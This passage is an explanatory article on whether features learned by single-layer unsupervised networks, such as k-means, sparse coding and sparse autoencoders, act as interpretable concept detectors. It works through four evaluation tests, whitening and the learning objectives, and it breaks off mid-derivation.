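# Whether features learned by single-layer unsupervised networks are interpretable concept detectors

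## One-layer feature learners and what counts as a concept detector

A single-layer unsupervised network learns a set of small patterns from unlabelled data, then describes any new input by how strongly it matches each pattern. A linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum, can sort inputs into classes using this description instead of the raw pixels. Around 2011, such systems matched or beat much deeper networks at recognising small photographs. That raised the question of whether any single pattern stands for something a person could name, such as a wheel or a face. The question now arises again for sparse autoencoders, one-layer learners that researchers train on the internal activity of large language models. The answer depends a good deal on what "stands for" means, and people have used the phrase in at least four different ways.

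### From one photograph to a label

The standard version of the system comes from *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011). For example, the task might be to assign one of ten labels, such as frog, ship or truck, to a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a frog.

To learn its patterns, the system first cuts small squares, called patches, from random places in a large set of images. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 numbers, with no label for what it shows. The program subtracts each patch's average and divides by its standard deviation, which evens out brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm then uses the patches to produce a set of, say, 1,600 filters, called the dictionary. Each filter is also a list of 108 numbers, so it has the same shape as a patch. Coates and colleagues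 treated the learning algorithm as a "black box", so quite different algorithms can be swapped in without changing the other steps.

Now the frog. A 6-by-6 window slides across the photograph one pixel at a time, stopping at 27 × 27 = 729 positions. At each stop an encoder compares the patch under the window with every filter. One simple encoder multiplies patch and filter entry by entry, adds up the products, subtracts a fixed threshold and replaces any negative result with zero:

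$$f_k(x) = \max(0,\; w_k \cdot x - \alpha)$$

Here $x$ is the patch, $w_k$ is filter number $k$ and $\alpha$ is the threshold. For example, a 2 by 2 greyscale patch with brightness 0.9 and 0.1 in each row is bright on the left and dark on the right. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so it normalises to 1, −1, 1, −1. With the threshold at zero, a filter with entries 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 gives a response of 2. A filter with entries 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, which matches a patch that is bright on top and dark below, gives 0.

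A unit is one output of this step, consisting of a filter and the rule that turns it into a response. The 1,600 units make up the layer. The network counts as single-layer because no second set of learned filters takes these responses as input.

The frog photograph is now represented by 729 × 1,600 responses, more than a million numbers. To reduce them, the program divides the image into four quadrants and adds up each unit's responses within each quadrant, which leaves 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 numbers. Each pooled number records how much of a pattern a quadrant contains, but not exactly where it was. Only the last step, a linear classifier, uses labels. It has 6,400 weights for each of the ten labels, fitted to photographs with known labels. It multiplies the pooled numbers by each label's weights, adds up the products and picks the label with the highest total.

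Coates (2012), in *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, gives notation that makes the division of labour plain. In supervised learning an algorithm receives inputs $x$ paired with correct answers $y$ and adjusts its parameters until its predictions fit the answers. In unsupervised learning it receives the inputs alone. The whole pipeline computes a score

$$\hat{y} = \theta^{\top}\Phi(x;\Theta)$$

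where $\Theta$ stands for the dictionary, $\Phi$ for the mapping from an input to its unit responses and $\theta$ for the classifier's weights. A conventional supervised network tunes $\Theta$ and $\theta$ together against the labels. Here the unlabelled patches fix $\Theta$ beforehand, and the labels affect only $\theta$.

So frog labels cannot have turned any filter into a frog detector. If a unit does respond to frogs, that response came from regularities in the images, which is most of what makes the unit interesting. But unlabelled images may still have been selected. Coates points out that in a collection of tightly cropped objects, the classes already form separate clusters, with no partial objects or clutter between them, even if the algorithm never receives the labels.

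### Why anyone expected meaningful units

One-layer learners began as building blocks for deep networks. For a long time researchers believed deep networks were too difficult to train, and *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* notes that they generally did no better, and often worse, than networks with one or two hidden layers. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) addressed this by training one layer without labels, freezing it, and training the next layer on its outputs. Over the following years many groups built deep networks this way, using different one-layer learners.

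Unsupervised learning appealed to researchers partly because unlabelled images cost almost nothing. They also hoped that the layers would find the parts the world is made of. Hinton and colleagues generated pictures from the top layer of their network and wrote, half playfully, of looking into its "mind". Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their review *Representation Learning*, set the goal of disentangling the explanatory factors behind the data, which for a photograph would include the light sources, the shapes of the objects and their surface materials. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, started from the "grandmother neuron", a conjecture in neuroscience that some brain cells respond to one very specific class of thing. They reasoned that if a network could acquire a face-selective unit from unlabelled pictures,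 a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just from seeing many of them. Coates reports a strong intuition among researchers that the algorithms ought to discover object parts or whole object classes, but adds that it was unclear whether the existing ones could.

These hopes involve different kinds of unit. Bengio and colleagues favoured distributed representations, in which several active units together represent a concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. Such a network could hold everything needed to recognise a frog without having a frog unit. A grandmother neuron, by contrast, is a single unit that represents one specific concept. Much of the later disagreement about whether learned features are "interpretable" seems to come from conflating the two.

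### Four tests

A claim that a unit is an interpretable concept detector can mean any of the following:

1. A person can describe what the unit responds to (the description test).
2. The unit's response, taken alone, separates a nameable concept from everything else (the detection test).
3. The description holds over the unit's whole range of responses and not only the strongest (the range test).
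4. The unit reflects something learned, so a random control would fail where it succeeds (the control test).

The tests apply to more than image filters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns a network's input into a single number. This includes a filter on patches, a neuron deep inside a large model and a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

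The description test is the easiest to run. Someone sorts a collection of inputs by the unit's response, takes the top ten or so and looks for what they share. The test is also lenient. In a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit responds only to the first three. A person looking at those three might write "pet" or "animal", and both fit perfectly. The other three pictures would rule out "animal", since they show animals the unit doesn't respond to, but the person looks only at the top inputs and so never sees them.

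For the detection test every picture counts, including those on which the unit stays at zero. The test needs two quantities. Precision is the share of the unit's responses that occur when the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the unit responds. For "pet" both are 100 per cent. For "animal" precision is still 100 per cent but recall drops to 50, because the unit misses three of the six animals. For "dog" recall is perfect and precision is two thirds, since the cat is a false alarm. (Oikarinen and colleagues score the description as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the two words.)

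Most nameable things are rare, which makes accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, nearly useless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a bicycle. A unit gives a graded response, so the tester must choose a threshold above which it counts as firing. The table compares a hypothetical unit at two thresholds with a rule that never fires.

| Rule | Photographs it fires on | With a bicycle | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
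|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, low threshold | 260 | 80 | 31% | 80% | 98.0% |
| Unit, high threshold | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% | 99.4% |
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.0% |

At the low threshold the unit finds four in five bicycles, yet its accuracy is lower than that of a rule that finds none. Precision and recall reveal the difference. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off between them in one number. Coates scored single units by this area when he searched for face detectors. Le and colleagues instead reported accuracy on 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces. Always answering "no face" scores 64.8 per cent on that set, so any accuracy figure from it has to be compared with that baseline.

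The range test exists because a unit's strongest responses are a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to snow and skiing but, lower in its range, to dog-like animals. Anyone who inspected only the top images would have labelled it "skiing". When they switched off units in that network one at a time, the 100 images with the strongest responses, out of 50,000, accounted on average for about 1.5 per cent of a unit's total effect on the network's output. The problem is at least as serious for one-layer learners. With one encoder that Coates and colleagues used, roughly half of all units respond above zero to any given patch, so weak and middling responses are normal.

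A description of a unit can similarly fail when the dataset changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined a unit in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated it most looked coherent within each dataset but differed between datasets. Those from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with their dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

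The control test guards against a different error, which is mistaking a chance match for a concept detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance. A search through 1,600 units for the best bicycle detector carries the same risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a system with randomised weights and checking whether the finding survives the comparison. For a one-layer learner, this can mean filling the dictionary with random numbers and making the same number of comparisons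 with the random filters.

Bolukbasi and colleagues included a control of this kind. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 units and for 27 of 33 random directions (weighted mixtures of units). A description of a unit's top sentences is therefore not evidence that training gave that particular unit a meaning. The description may still be true, since even a random mixture may really respond to sentences of some sort.

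### One unit, four verdicts

A hypothetical unit from a dictionary learned on street photographs would pass the description test if the ten patches that activate it most strongly all came from pedestrian crossings and a person labelled it "pedestrian crossing".

We then test the unit on 10,000 new photographs, 200 of which show a crossing. The unit fires on 1,000 photographs, and 150 of those contain a crossing. Recall is 75 per cent, but precision is only 15 per cent because the unit also fires on railings, window blinds and striped shirts, so it fails as a crossing detector. Suppose someone renames it "parallel stripes" and finds stripes in 1,050 of the photographs, including 950 of the 1,000 on which the unit fires. Precision is now 95 per cent and recall about 90 per cent, although the filter is the same. Whether a unit passes the detection test therefore depends on which concept it is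 tested for, and a unit that fails for one concept may pass for another.

Below the firing threshold, the same unit responds more weakly to single edges that run in the same direction as the stripes, such as a door frame, a kerb or a lamp post. These make up most of its non-zero responses, so "parallel stripes" fails the range test. For the control, a tester draws 1,600 random filters and searches them for the best stripe detector. The unit passes if the best one reaches only 40 per cent precision at the same recall, but fails if it reaches 93 per cent, even though the unit's own scores are the same in both cases. The tests can also disagree in the other direction, because training may produce a unit that no random filter resembles and that nobody can describe.

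### Why classification accuracy is not one of the tests

The success that drew attention to one-layer learners was success at classification, and it is tempting to read a high score as a sign that the units mean something. The arithmetic of the linear classifier shows why that does not follow. Write $\phi$ for the frog's 6,400 pooled responses and $\theta$ for the weights of one label, and let $R$ be any rotation of the 6,400-dimensional space. Replace the responses with $R\phi$ and the weights with $R\theta$. The score is unchanged:

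$$(R\theta)^{\top}(R\phi) = \theta^{\top}R^{\top}R\,\phi = \theta^{\top}\phi$$

Both versions give every photograph the same label, and their weights have the same overall size, so the usual penalty on large weights is the same for both. But each new response is a blend of up to 6,400 old ones, so a clean stripe detector in the original set would no longer be a separate feature.

Coates cautions that recognition performance is not a general measure of feature quality. Conversely, a unit that detected rain with perfect precision and recall could pass all four tests and still barely help a classifier distinguish frogs from ships.

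## How the filters are learned: whitening, clustering, sparse coding and autoencoders

Labels do not shape the filters, so what a unit learns to respond to depends only on the patches and the objective, which is the quantity that the learning algorithm minimizes or maximizes. The program alters the patches twice before learning starts. The second alteration, whitening, largely determines what the simplest learner can find.

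### Brightness, contrast and the pixel next door

The first change is the normalisation from the frog example, which makes two patches identical if they differ only in brightness and contrast. A 2 by 2 patch with 0.6 and 0.4 in each row normalises to 1, −1, 1, −1, as the patch with 0.9 and 0.1 did. Coates subtracts one average for the whole patch, not one per colour channel, so a plain red patch stays red.

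The remaining data is still very repetitive. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, report a correlation of about 0.9 between neighbouring pixels in photographs of natural scenes. The correlation falls with distance, and removing the patch average lowers it further but does not eliminate it. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, found the same pattern in the small web photographs from which he built the ten-label CIFAR-10 dataset. A pixel's green value closely tracked its neighbour's green value, and tracked the neighbour's red and blue values slightly less closely. He worried that a model trained on such data would "merely learn that nearby pixels are similar". Whitening removes this correlation before training, so the model has to learn other structure.

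### Whitening, with two pixels

Whitening starts from the covariance matrix. With $m$ patches $x^{(i)}$ and an average patch $\mu$, it is

$$C=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x^{(i)}-\mu)(x^{(i)}-\mu)^{\top}$$

For patches of 108 numbers, $C$ has 108 rows and 108 columns. Each entry records how far two pixel values rise and fall together, and the diagonal holds each value's variance. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction $u$ with $Cu=\lambda u$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the patches along that direction. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $U$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the matrix factors as $C=U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The version of whitening that Coates uses, zero-phase component analysis or ZCA, multiplies each centred patch by

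$$M=C^{-1/2}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

$U^{\top}$ first rotates the patch so that the eigenvectors become the coordinate axes, $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and $U$ rotates the result back.

Two neighbouring pixels from a larger patch are enough to show the effect. Suppose they take only these four pairs of values, equally often:

| Raw pair | What it shows | Whitened pair |
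|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | both light | (1, 1) |
| (−4, −4) | both dark | (−1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | light, then dark | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | dark, then light | (−1, 1) |

Each pixel has variance 8.5 and their covariance is 7.5, which gives a correlation of 0.88, close to the figure for real photographs. The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), the brightness the two pixels share, and along (1, −1), the difference between them. Their eigenvalues are 16 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviations, 4 and 1, and rotating back gives

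$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&-0.375\\-0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

For the pair (4, 4), the first whitened value is 0.625 × 4 − 0.375 × 4 = 1. The four raw pairs lie along a thin diagonal, and the four whitened pairs form the corners of a square, with variance 1 in each pixel and covariance 0. Each whitened pixel is a fraction of the original minus a smaller fraction of its neighbour, so whitening reduces the brightness the two pixels share and preserves the difference between them. In Krizhevsky's whitened photographs, the edges remain and areas of even colour go to zero.

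ZCA is only one way to get there. If a set of vectors is white, any rotation of it is white too. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write every whitening matrix as $QC^{-1/2}$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For centred vectors of dimension $d$, the expected squared distance between the original and the whitened vector is then

$$d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(QC^{1/2})+\mathrm{tr}(C)$$

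where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. This is smallest when $Q$ leaves everything in place, which makes ZCA the whitening that changes the data least. The common alternative, PCA whitening, omits the final rotation back. It would turn (4, 4) into (1.41, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 1.41), equally white, but with one number for shared brightness and one for the difference, neither of them a pixel. ZCA-whitened patches still look like patches, and a person can view a filter learned from them as a small picture. K-means, the clustering method described next, depends only on distances, and rotations preserve distances, so it finds the same clusters either way. The choice makes filters easier to look at without changing what k-means learns.

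The formula has a practical snag. Subtracting the average forces the 108 numbers of every patch to sum to zero, so the patches have no variance at all along one direction, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ would divide by zero. Programs therefore add a small constant $\epsilon$ to each eigenvalue:

$$M_\epsilon=U(\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}$$

Falez, Tirilly and Bilasco (2020), in *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening*, note that $\epsilon$ also acts as a low-pass filter, which means it reduces the finest detail. In the two-pixel example, setting $\epsilon=1$ gives a variance of 16/17, or 0.94, along shared brightness but only 0.5 along the difference. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore controls how white the patches are, which influences how much fine detail the filters pick up. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) applies the same formula to the vectors that represent computer code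 in a search system, again using $\epsilon$ to control the strength of the whitening.

### K-means, and why raw patches give it smooth centroids

K-means describes every patch by the nearest of $K$ typical patches, called centroids. Writing $D^{(k)}$ for centroid number $k$ and $c_i$ for the centroid assigned to patch $i$, the algorithm looks for

$$\min_{D,c}\;\sum_i\lVert x^{(i)}-D^{(c_i)}\rVert^2$$

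K-means assigns each patch to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats these two steps. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the patches and their centroids. The final centroids are the filters.

One iteration with two centroids on the four raw pairs shows how correlated pixels affect this procedure. Centroid A starts at (4, 4), an evenly light pair, and centroid B starts at (1, −1), a contrasting pair.

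| Pair | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 34 | A |
| (1, −1) | 34 | 0 | B |
| (−1, 1) | 34 | 8 | B |
| (−4, −4) | 128 | 34 | B |

A has only one pair and does not move. B moves to the average of its three pairs, (−1.33, −1.33), and the total squared distance falls from 42 to 25.3. A second iteration changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. B started as a light-dark contrast and became an evenly dark patch in one step, because its two contrast pairs cancelled out and the average shifted towards the dark pair, which is far from all the others.

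On the whitened pairs, with A at (1, 1) and B at (1, −1), the pair (−1, 1) goes to A and (−1, −1) goes to B. The centroids move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and neither is an even patch.

In real patches, the covariance of two pixels depends mostly on the distance between them, so the eigenvectors are close to sinusoids, which are regular waves of light and dark. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the variance along them falls roughly with the square of the frequency. A wave with four times as many stripes across the patch has about one sixteenth of the variance, the same ratio as in the two-pixel example. The squared distance between a patch and a centroid is a sum over these directions, so most of it comes from the broad waves. K-means reduces the total fastest by spreading its centroids along those waves, producing centroids that are, for example, light at the top and dark at the bottom, or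 gradually changing from left to right. An edge one pixel wide contributes too little to get its own centroid. Whitening sets the variance to 1 in every direction, so fine detail counts as much as broad variation. Coates and colleagues concluded that clustering algorithms cannot handle the correlations in raw patches.

The eigenvectors themselves make a poor dictionary of filters. Hyvärinen and colleagues computed them for 32-by-32 patches and found little meaningful spatial structure after the first 50 or so. Many of the later ones have nearly equal variance, so the mixture of them that comes out depends on the random sample of patches. The hundredth eigenvector, for example, looked different for each sample. There are also at most as many eigenvectors as numbers in a patch, which limits a dictionary for 6-by-6 colour patches to 108 filters.

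Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each input is a mixture of independent sources and looks for the filters that separate them. Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) proved in *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* that k-means can recover these filters from whitened data if the sources are sparse, meaning that each is near zero most of the time. This is about the best theoretical reason to expect a centroid to stand for something. But the proof applies only if the data are a mixture of sparse, independent sources, and it does not show that a source is an object or part of one.

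### From one centroid to a few filters

Plain k-means treats a faint edge and a strong one as different patches. Its gain-shape form, also called spherical k-means, separates the pattern from its strength. Let $D$ be the matrix with the filters as columns and $z^{(i)}$ the code of patch $i$, one coefficient per filter. The objective is

$$\min_{D,z}\;\sum_i\lVert Dz^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\rVert^2$$

where every filter has length 1 and every code has at most one non-zero coefficient. If a patch $x$ uses filter $d$, its best coefficient is $d\cdot x$, and the error left over is $\lVert x\rVert^2-(d\cdot x)^2$. The algorithm therefore gives each patch the filter with the largest $|d\cdot x|$. It then replaces each filter with the sum of its patches, each multiplied by its coefficient, and rescales the filter to length 1.

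The filter (0.71, −0.71) reconstructs the pairs (2, −2), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1) without error, using the coefficients 2.83, 0.71 and −1.41. The dark side comes first in the last pair and second in the other two. Because the filter represents both orders, the description "light on the left" fits only the pairs with positive coefficients.

K-means allows only one non-zero coefficient per patch, so it needs a separate centroid for each combination of features. If patches combine one of ten edges with one of ten colour tints, K-means needs 100 centroids, while a learner that can add two filters together needs 20. Orthogonal matching pursuit allows up to a fixed number of non-zero coefficients. It picks the filter that most reduces the remaining error, refits the coefficients of all the filters chosen so far, and repeats until it reaches the limit.

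Sparse coding drops the fixed number and charges for activity instead:

$$\min_{D,z}\;\sum_i\Big(\lVert Dz^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k|z^{(i)}_k|\Big),\qquad \lVert D^{(k)}\rVert\le 1$$

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The filters need a length limit because optimization could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every coefficient tiny and every filter huge.

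The L1 penalty gives filters that match the input only weakly a coefficient of exactly zero. For one filter $d$ of length 1 with coefficient $z$, let $a=d\cdot x$. The cost is then $z^2-2az+\beta|z|$, apart from a constant. With $\beta=1$ and $a=2$, the minimum is at $z=1.5$. With $a=0.4$, the same calculation gives −0.1, but it is valid only for positive $z$, so the minimum is at $z=0$.

Sparse coding trains by alternating minimisation. It switches between finding each patch's code separately with the dictionary fixed and fitting the dictionary by least squares with the codes fixed. Each step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Optimising both together is not a convex problem, so runs that start from different dictionaries can end with different filters. Encoding is also slow, because it requires solving an optimisation problem for every patch.

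This objective favors accurate descriptions with a low sparsity penalty, which are not always the descriptions a person would choose. Suppose two filters of length 1 are at right angles, one for a texture and one for a tint, and the two patterns always appear together, each with a coefficient of 1. Coding them separately gives a penalty of $2\beta$. A single filter of length 1 for the blend needs one coefficient of 1.41, which gives a penalty of $1.41\beta$ with the same error. Sparse coding will therefore merge them. What a filter represents depends on which patterns occur together in the training data, so a single unit can respond to a blend that a person would describe as two separate concepts.

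### The early sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder replaces the slow search for a code with a fixed calculation. It is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The encoder computes

$$z=g(Wx+b_1),\qquad g(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

where $g$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The decoder rebuilds the patch as $\hat{x}=W^{\top}z+b_2$. Both halves use the same weights $W$, an arrangement that tends to keep the filters different from one another and rules out a tiny encoder paired with a huge decoder. The rows of $W$ are the filters.

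With many units, good reconstruction alone would be too easy, so the objective includes a penalty for activity above or below a low target $\gamma$. If $\bar z_k$ is the average activity of unit $k$ over the patches, the penalty has the form

$$\min_{W,b_1,b_2}\;\sum_i\lVert\hat{x}^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k\left[\bar z_k\log\frac{\bar z_k}{\gamma}+(1-\bar z_k)\log\frac{1-\bar z_k}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

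The bracket is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the target is 0.05, a unit with average activity 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.83, one at 0.2 a penalty of 0.14, and one at exactly 0.05 none. A unit at 0.01 incurs 0.02, so too little activity is also penalized. Training uses gradient descent. Backpropagation computes how the total changes with each weight, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

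The sparsity target is poorly suited to learning concept detectors because it pushes all units towards the same average activity, while nameable things differ widely in how often they occur. A horizontal edge may appear in one patch in ten and the spoke of a bicycle wheel in one in ten thousand.

Coates and colleagues chose the target, along with the autoencoder's other settings, by cross-validation on each benchmark. They trained with several values, tested each on held-out examples and kept the best. If the test was classification accuracy, as seems likely, the labels did influence the filters, though only through a few numbers. K-means has no such settings apart from the number of centroids, and Coates and colleagues count this as one of its major advantages.

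### Learners that model probability

The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) assigns a probability to every possible patch, and training raises the probability of the real ones. It has visible units $v_i$, which hold the patch, and hidden units $h_j$, which are either on or off. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with no connections inside either group. In the simplest version, with visible units that are also on or off, each joint state has an energy

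$$E(v,h)=-\sum_{i,j}v_ih_jw_{ij}-\sum_i a_iv_i-\sum_j b_jh_j$$

and a probability proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$, so low energy means high probability. For pixel values, which are not simply on or off, Krizhevsky replaced the term for each visible bias with a parabola, $(v_i-a_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$, and divided $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ in the connection term. Each pixel can then favour a particular value.

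The objective is the total log-probability of the training patches, $\sum_c\log p(v^{(c)})$. Its gradient gives the update

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,\big(\mathrm{E}_{\text{data}}[v_ih_j]-\mathrm{E}_{\text{model}}[v_ih_j]\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The data term is the average product of the two units when real patches occupy the visible units, and it is easy to compute. The model term is the same average over everything the model could generate, and with 100 on-off units in each group that means $2^{200}$ states.

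Contrastive divergence approximates the model term with a short sampling procedure. The program sets the visible units to a real patch, samples the hidden units, uses them to generate a reconstruction of the patch, and samples the hidden units again. If a visible and a hidden unit are both on for the real patch but not for the reconstruction, the weight between them grows. The method lowers the energy of real patches and raises the energy of reconstructions. Krizhevsky points out the weakness that regions far from any training patch get no direct correction.

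The sparse version uses the same kind of activity penalty as the autoencoder. Both compute their response to a patch as a sigmoid of $Wx+b$, so they differ mainly in how $W$ is learned.

A Gaussian mixture model also maximises the probability of the patches, but with a simpler story about where they come from. Each patch belongs to one of $K$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

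Here $\pi_k$ is the share of patches in cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its covariance. The expectation–maximisation algorithm is like k-means with graded membership. It computes the probability that each patch belongs to each cloud, then re-estimates every cloud from the patches, weighted by those probabilities. Coates gave each cloud a diagonal covariance, so pixels can have different variances but are uncorrelated within a cloud. He started the centres from a single k-means iteration, and found that running k-means to the end first gave much the same features as k-means alone.

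Bahroun and Soltoggio (2017), in *Online Representation Learning with Single and Multi-layer Hebbian Networks for Image Classification*, trained one layer on an objective that neither reconstructs patches nor models their probability. It chooses responses $y\ge 0$ to minimise

$$\sum_{s,t}\big(x^{(s)}\cdot x^{(t)}-y^{(s)}\cdot y^{(t)}\big)^2$$

so that similar patches get similar responses. Even so, raw patches produced blurred filters and whitened patches sharp, local ones. Whitening clearly matters to more than k-means.

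### What the objectives leave out

The formulas contain patches, filters, responses and a few fixed settings, but no term for an object, class, word or edge. Shuffling the 108 positions in every patch the same way would show this. The patches would look like noise to a person, but distances, dot products and variances would stay the same, so each objective would keep its value. A learner whose starting point was shuffled to match would arrive at the same filters, shuffled, with the same responses. Whether two pixels are neighbours affects the calculation only through how their values vary together.

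The objectives also don't depend on where a patch came from. If a patch of a frog's eye and a patch of a car's headlight have the same 108 values, every unit responds to them identically. Two patches of frog skin, one green and one brown, may have very different values even though a person would call both "frog".

Frequency, however, matters a great deal. Suppose k-means has one more centroid to place, and 50 patches show the hub of a wheel, each at a squared distance of 40 from its current centroid. A centroid that fitted the hubs perfectly would reduce the total squared distance by about 2,000. Using it to separate two slightly different edge angles might reduce the squared distance by only 1 per patch, but across 5,000 edge patches that would be 5,000. The centroid therefore goes to the edges, and the hubs stay in a cluster with other patches. A part of an object gets its own filter only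 if it is common in the collection and looks nearly the same each time, as an eye might in thousands of aligned portraits.

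## What the learned filters represent

In natural photographs, the patterns common enough to get their own filters are mostly edges. A typical learned filter has a light band next to a dark one, at one angle and in one part of the patch, with values near zero everywhere else. Some have a third or fourth band, which makes them look more like a bar or a few stripes. The usual mathematical description is the Gabor function, a wave that fades out away from its centre:

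$$g(u,v)=\exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi u}{\ell}+\psi\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the position across the stripes and $v$ the position along them, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size of the filter, and $\ell$ is the width of one light-dark cycle. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes sideways. At $\psi=0$ the filter has a light bar in the middle, and a shift of a quarter cycle puts a border between light and dark there instead. The term "edge filter" usually covers both cases.

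Networks trained on colour images also learn colour patterns. Falez and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale and extracting edges before training prevents this.

### Edges from sparse coding

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a sparse coding model on ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They whitened the images but suppressed the finest detail. The model had 192 filters for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, all starting as random numbers. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the filters were localised, oriented and selective for one scale of detail. The penalty on activity was $\log(1+z^2)$, but using the absolute value instead gave similar filters.

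The result attracted attention because the filters resembled simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. These cells respond to light and dark at one place and one angle. Olshausen and Field reported that their filters were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 times for simple cells. The coarsest stripes a filter responded to were about 2.1 times as wide as the finest (1.1 octaves), against about 2.8 times (1.5 octaves) for the cells. The filters were therefore somewhat stubbier and more narrowly tuned than the cells, but clearly similar to them.

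Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, learned edge filters with a different objective. They applied independent component analysis to 17,595 whitened patches from four pictures of trees and leaves. Most of the 144 filters were again localised and oriented.

They also measured how sparse the responses were, using kurtosis. For a response $s$ with mean zero, this is

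$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{E}[s^4]}{\mathrm{E}[s^2]^2}-3$$

A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has a kurtosis of 0. A response that is zero on nine patches in ten and $+3.16$ or $-3.16$ on the rest has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 7. A high kurtosis therefore means that a filter's response is near zero on most patches and strong on a few. The average kurtosis was 10.0 for the edge filters, 4.5 for the ZCA whitening filters and 3.7 for the principal components (the eigenvectors from the previous section).

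A picture of a filter can show either the weights that multiply the patch or the basis function, which is the pattern the unit contributes when the model rebuilds the patch. The two can differ, so describing a unit from its picture requires knowing which one is shown. For Bell and Sejnowski's unwhitened patches, the weights were thin, local edges, and the basis functions were broader edges that extended across the patch. On whitened patches, the two coincided.

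These filters matched the cortex less closely, because most of them picked up fine detail, whereas simple cells cover several octaves of spatial frequency. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, they got basis functions at several scales, much like his. So part of the difference between the two results came from the preprocessing.

### K-means gives nearly the same picture

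Sparse coding and independent component analysis both favour sparse responses, so their agreement may not seem very surprising. K-means does not explicitly favour them. Coates and colleagues displayed randomly selected filters from k-means, a Gaussian mixture, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse Boltzmann machine, each trained on 8-by-8 patches from CIFAR-10 with and without whitening. The autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine produced Gabor-like filters on whitened patches and, to a lesser extent, on raw ones. K-means and the Gaussian mixture, the two clustering methods, needed whitening to produce sharply localised filters, which were then very similar to the others.

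The comparison is by eye, with no measure of similarity between the dictionaries, but the filters shown were chosen at random rather than selected as the best examples. The finding makes edge filters somewhat less mysterious, since an algorithm that only averages groups of similar patches can produce them.

### Why such different rules agree

Whitening explains part of the agreement, because it removes the correlations between pixels that would otherwise dominate, but it can't explain why the filters are edges. Whitened patches have the same variance in every direction, so some other property of the patches must favour some directions over others.

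The two-pixel example from the previous section shows what that is. Its whitened pairs were (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Take a filter of length 1 that points at an angle $\varphi$ from the first pixel's axis, so its entries are $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. Its response has variance 1 whatever the angle, but the average fourth power of the response is

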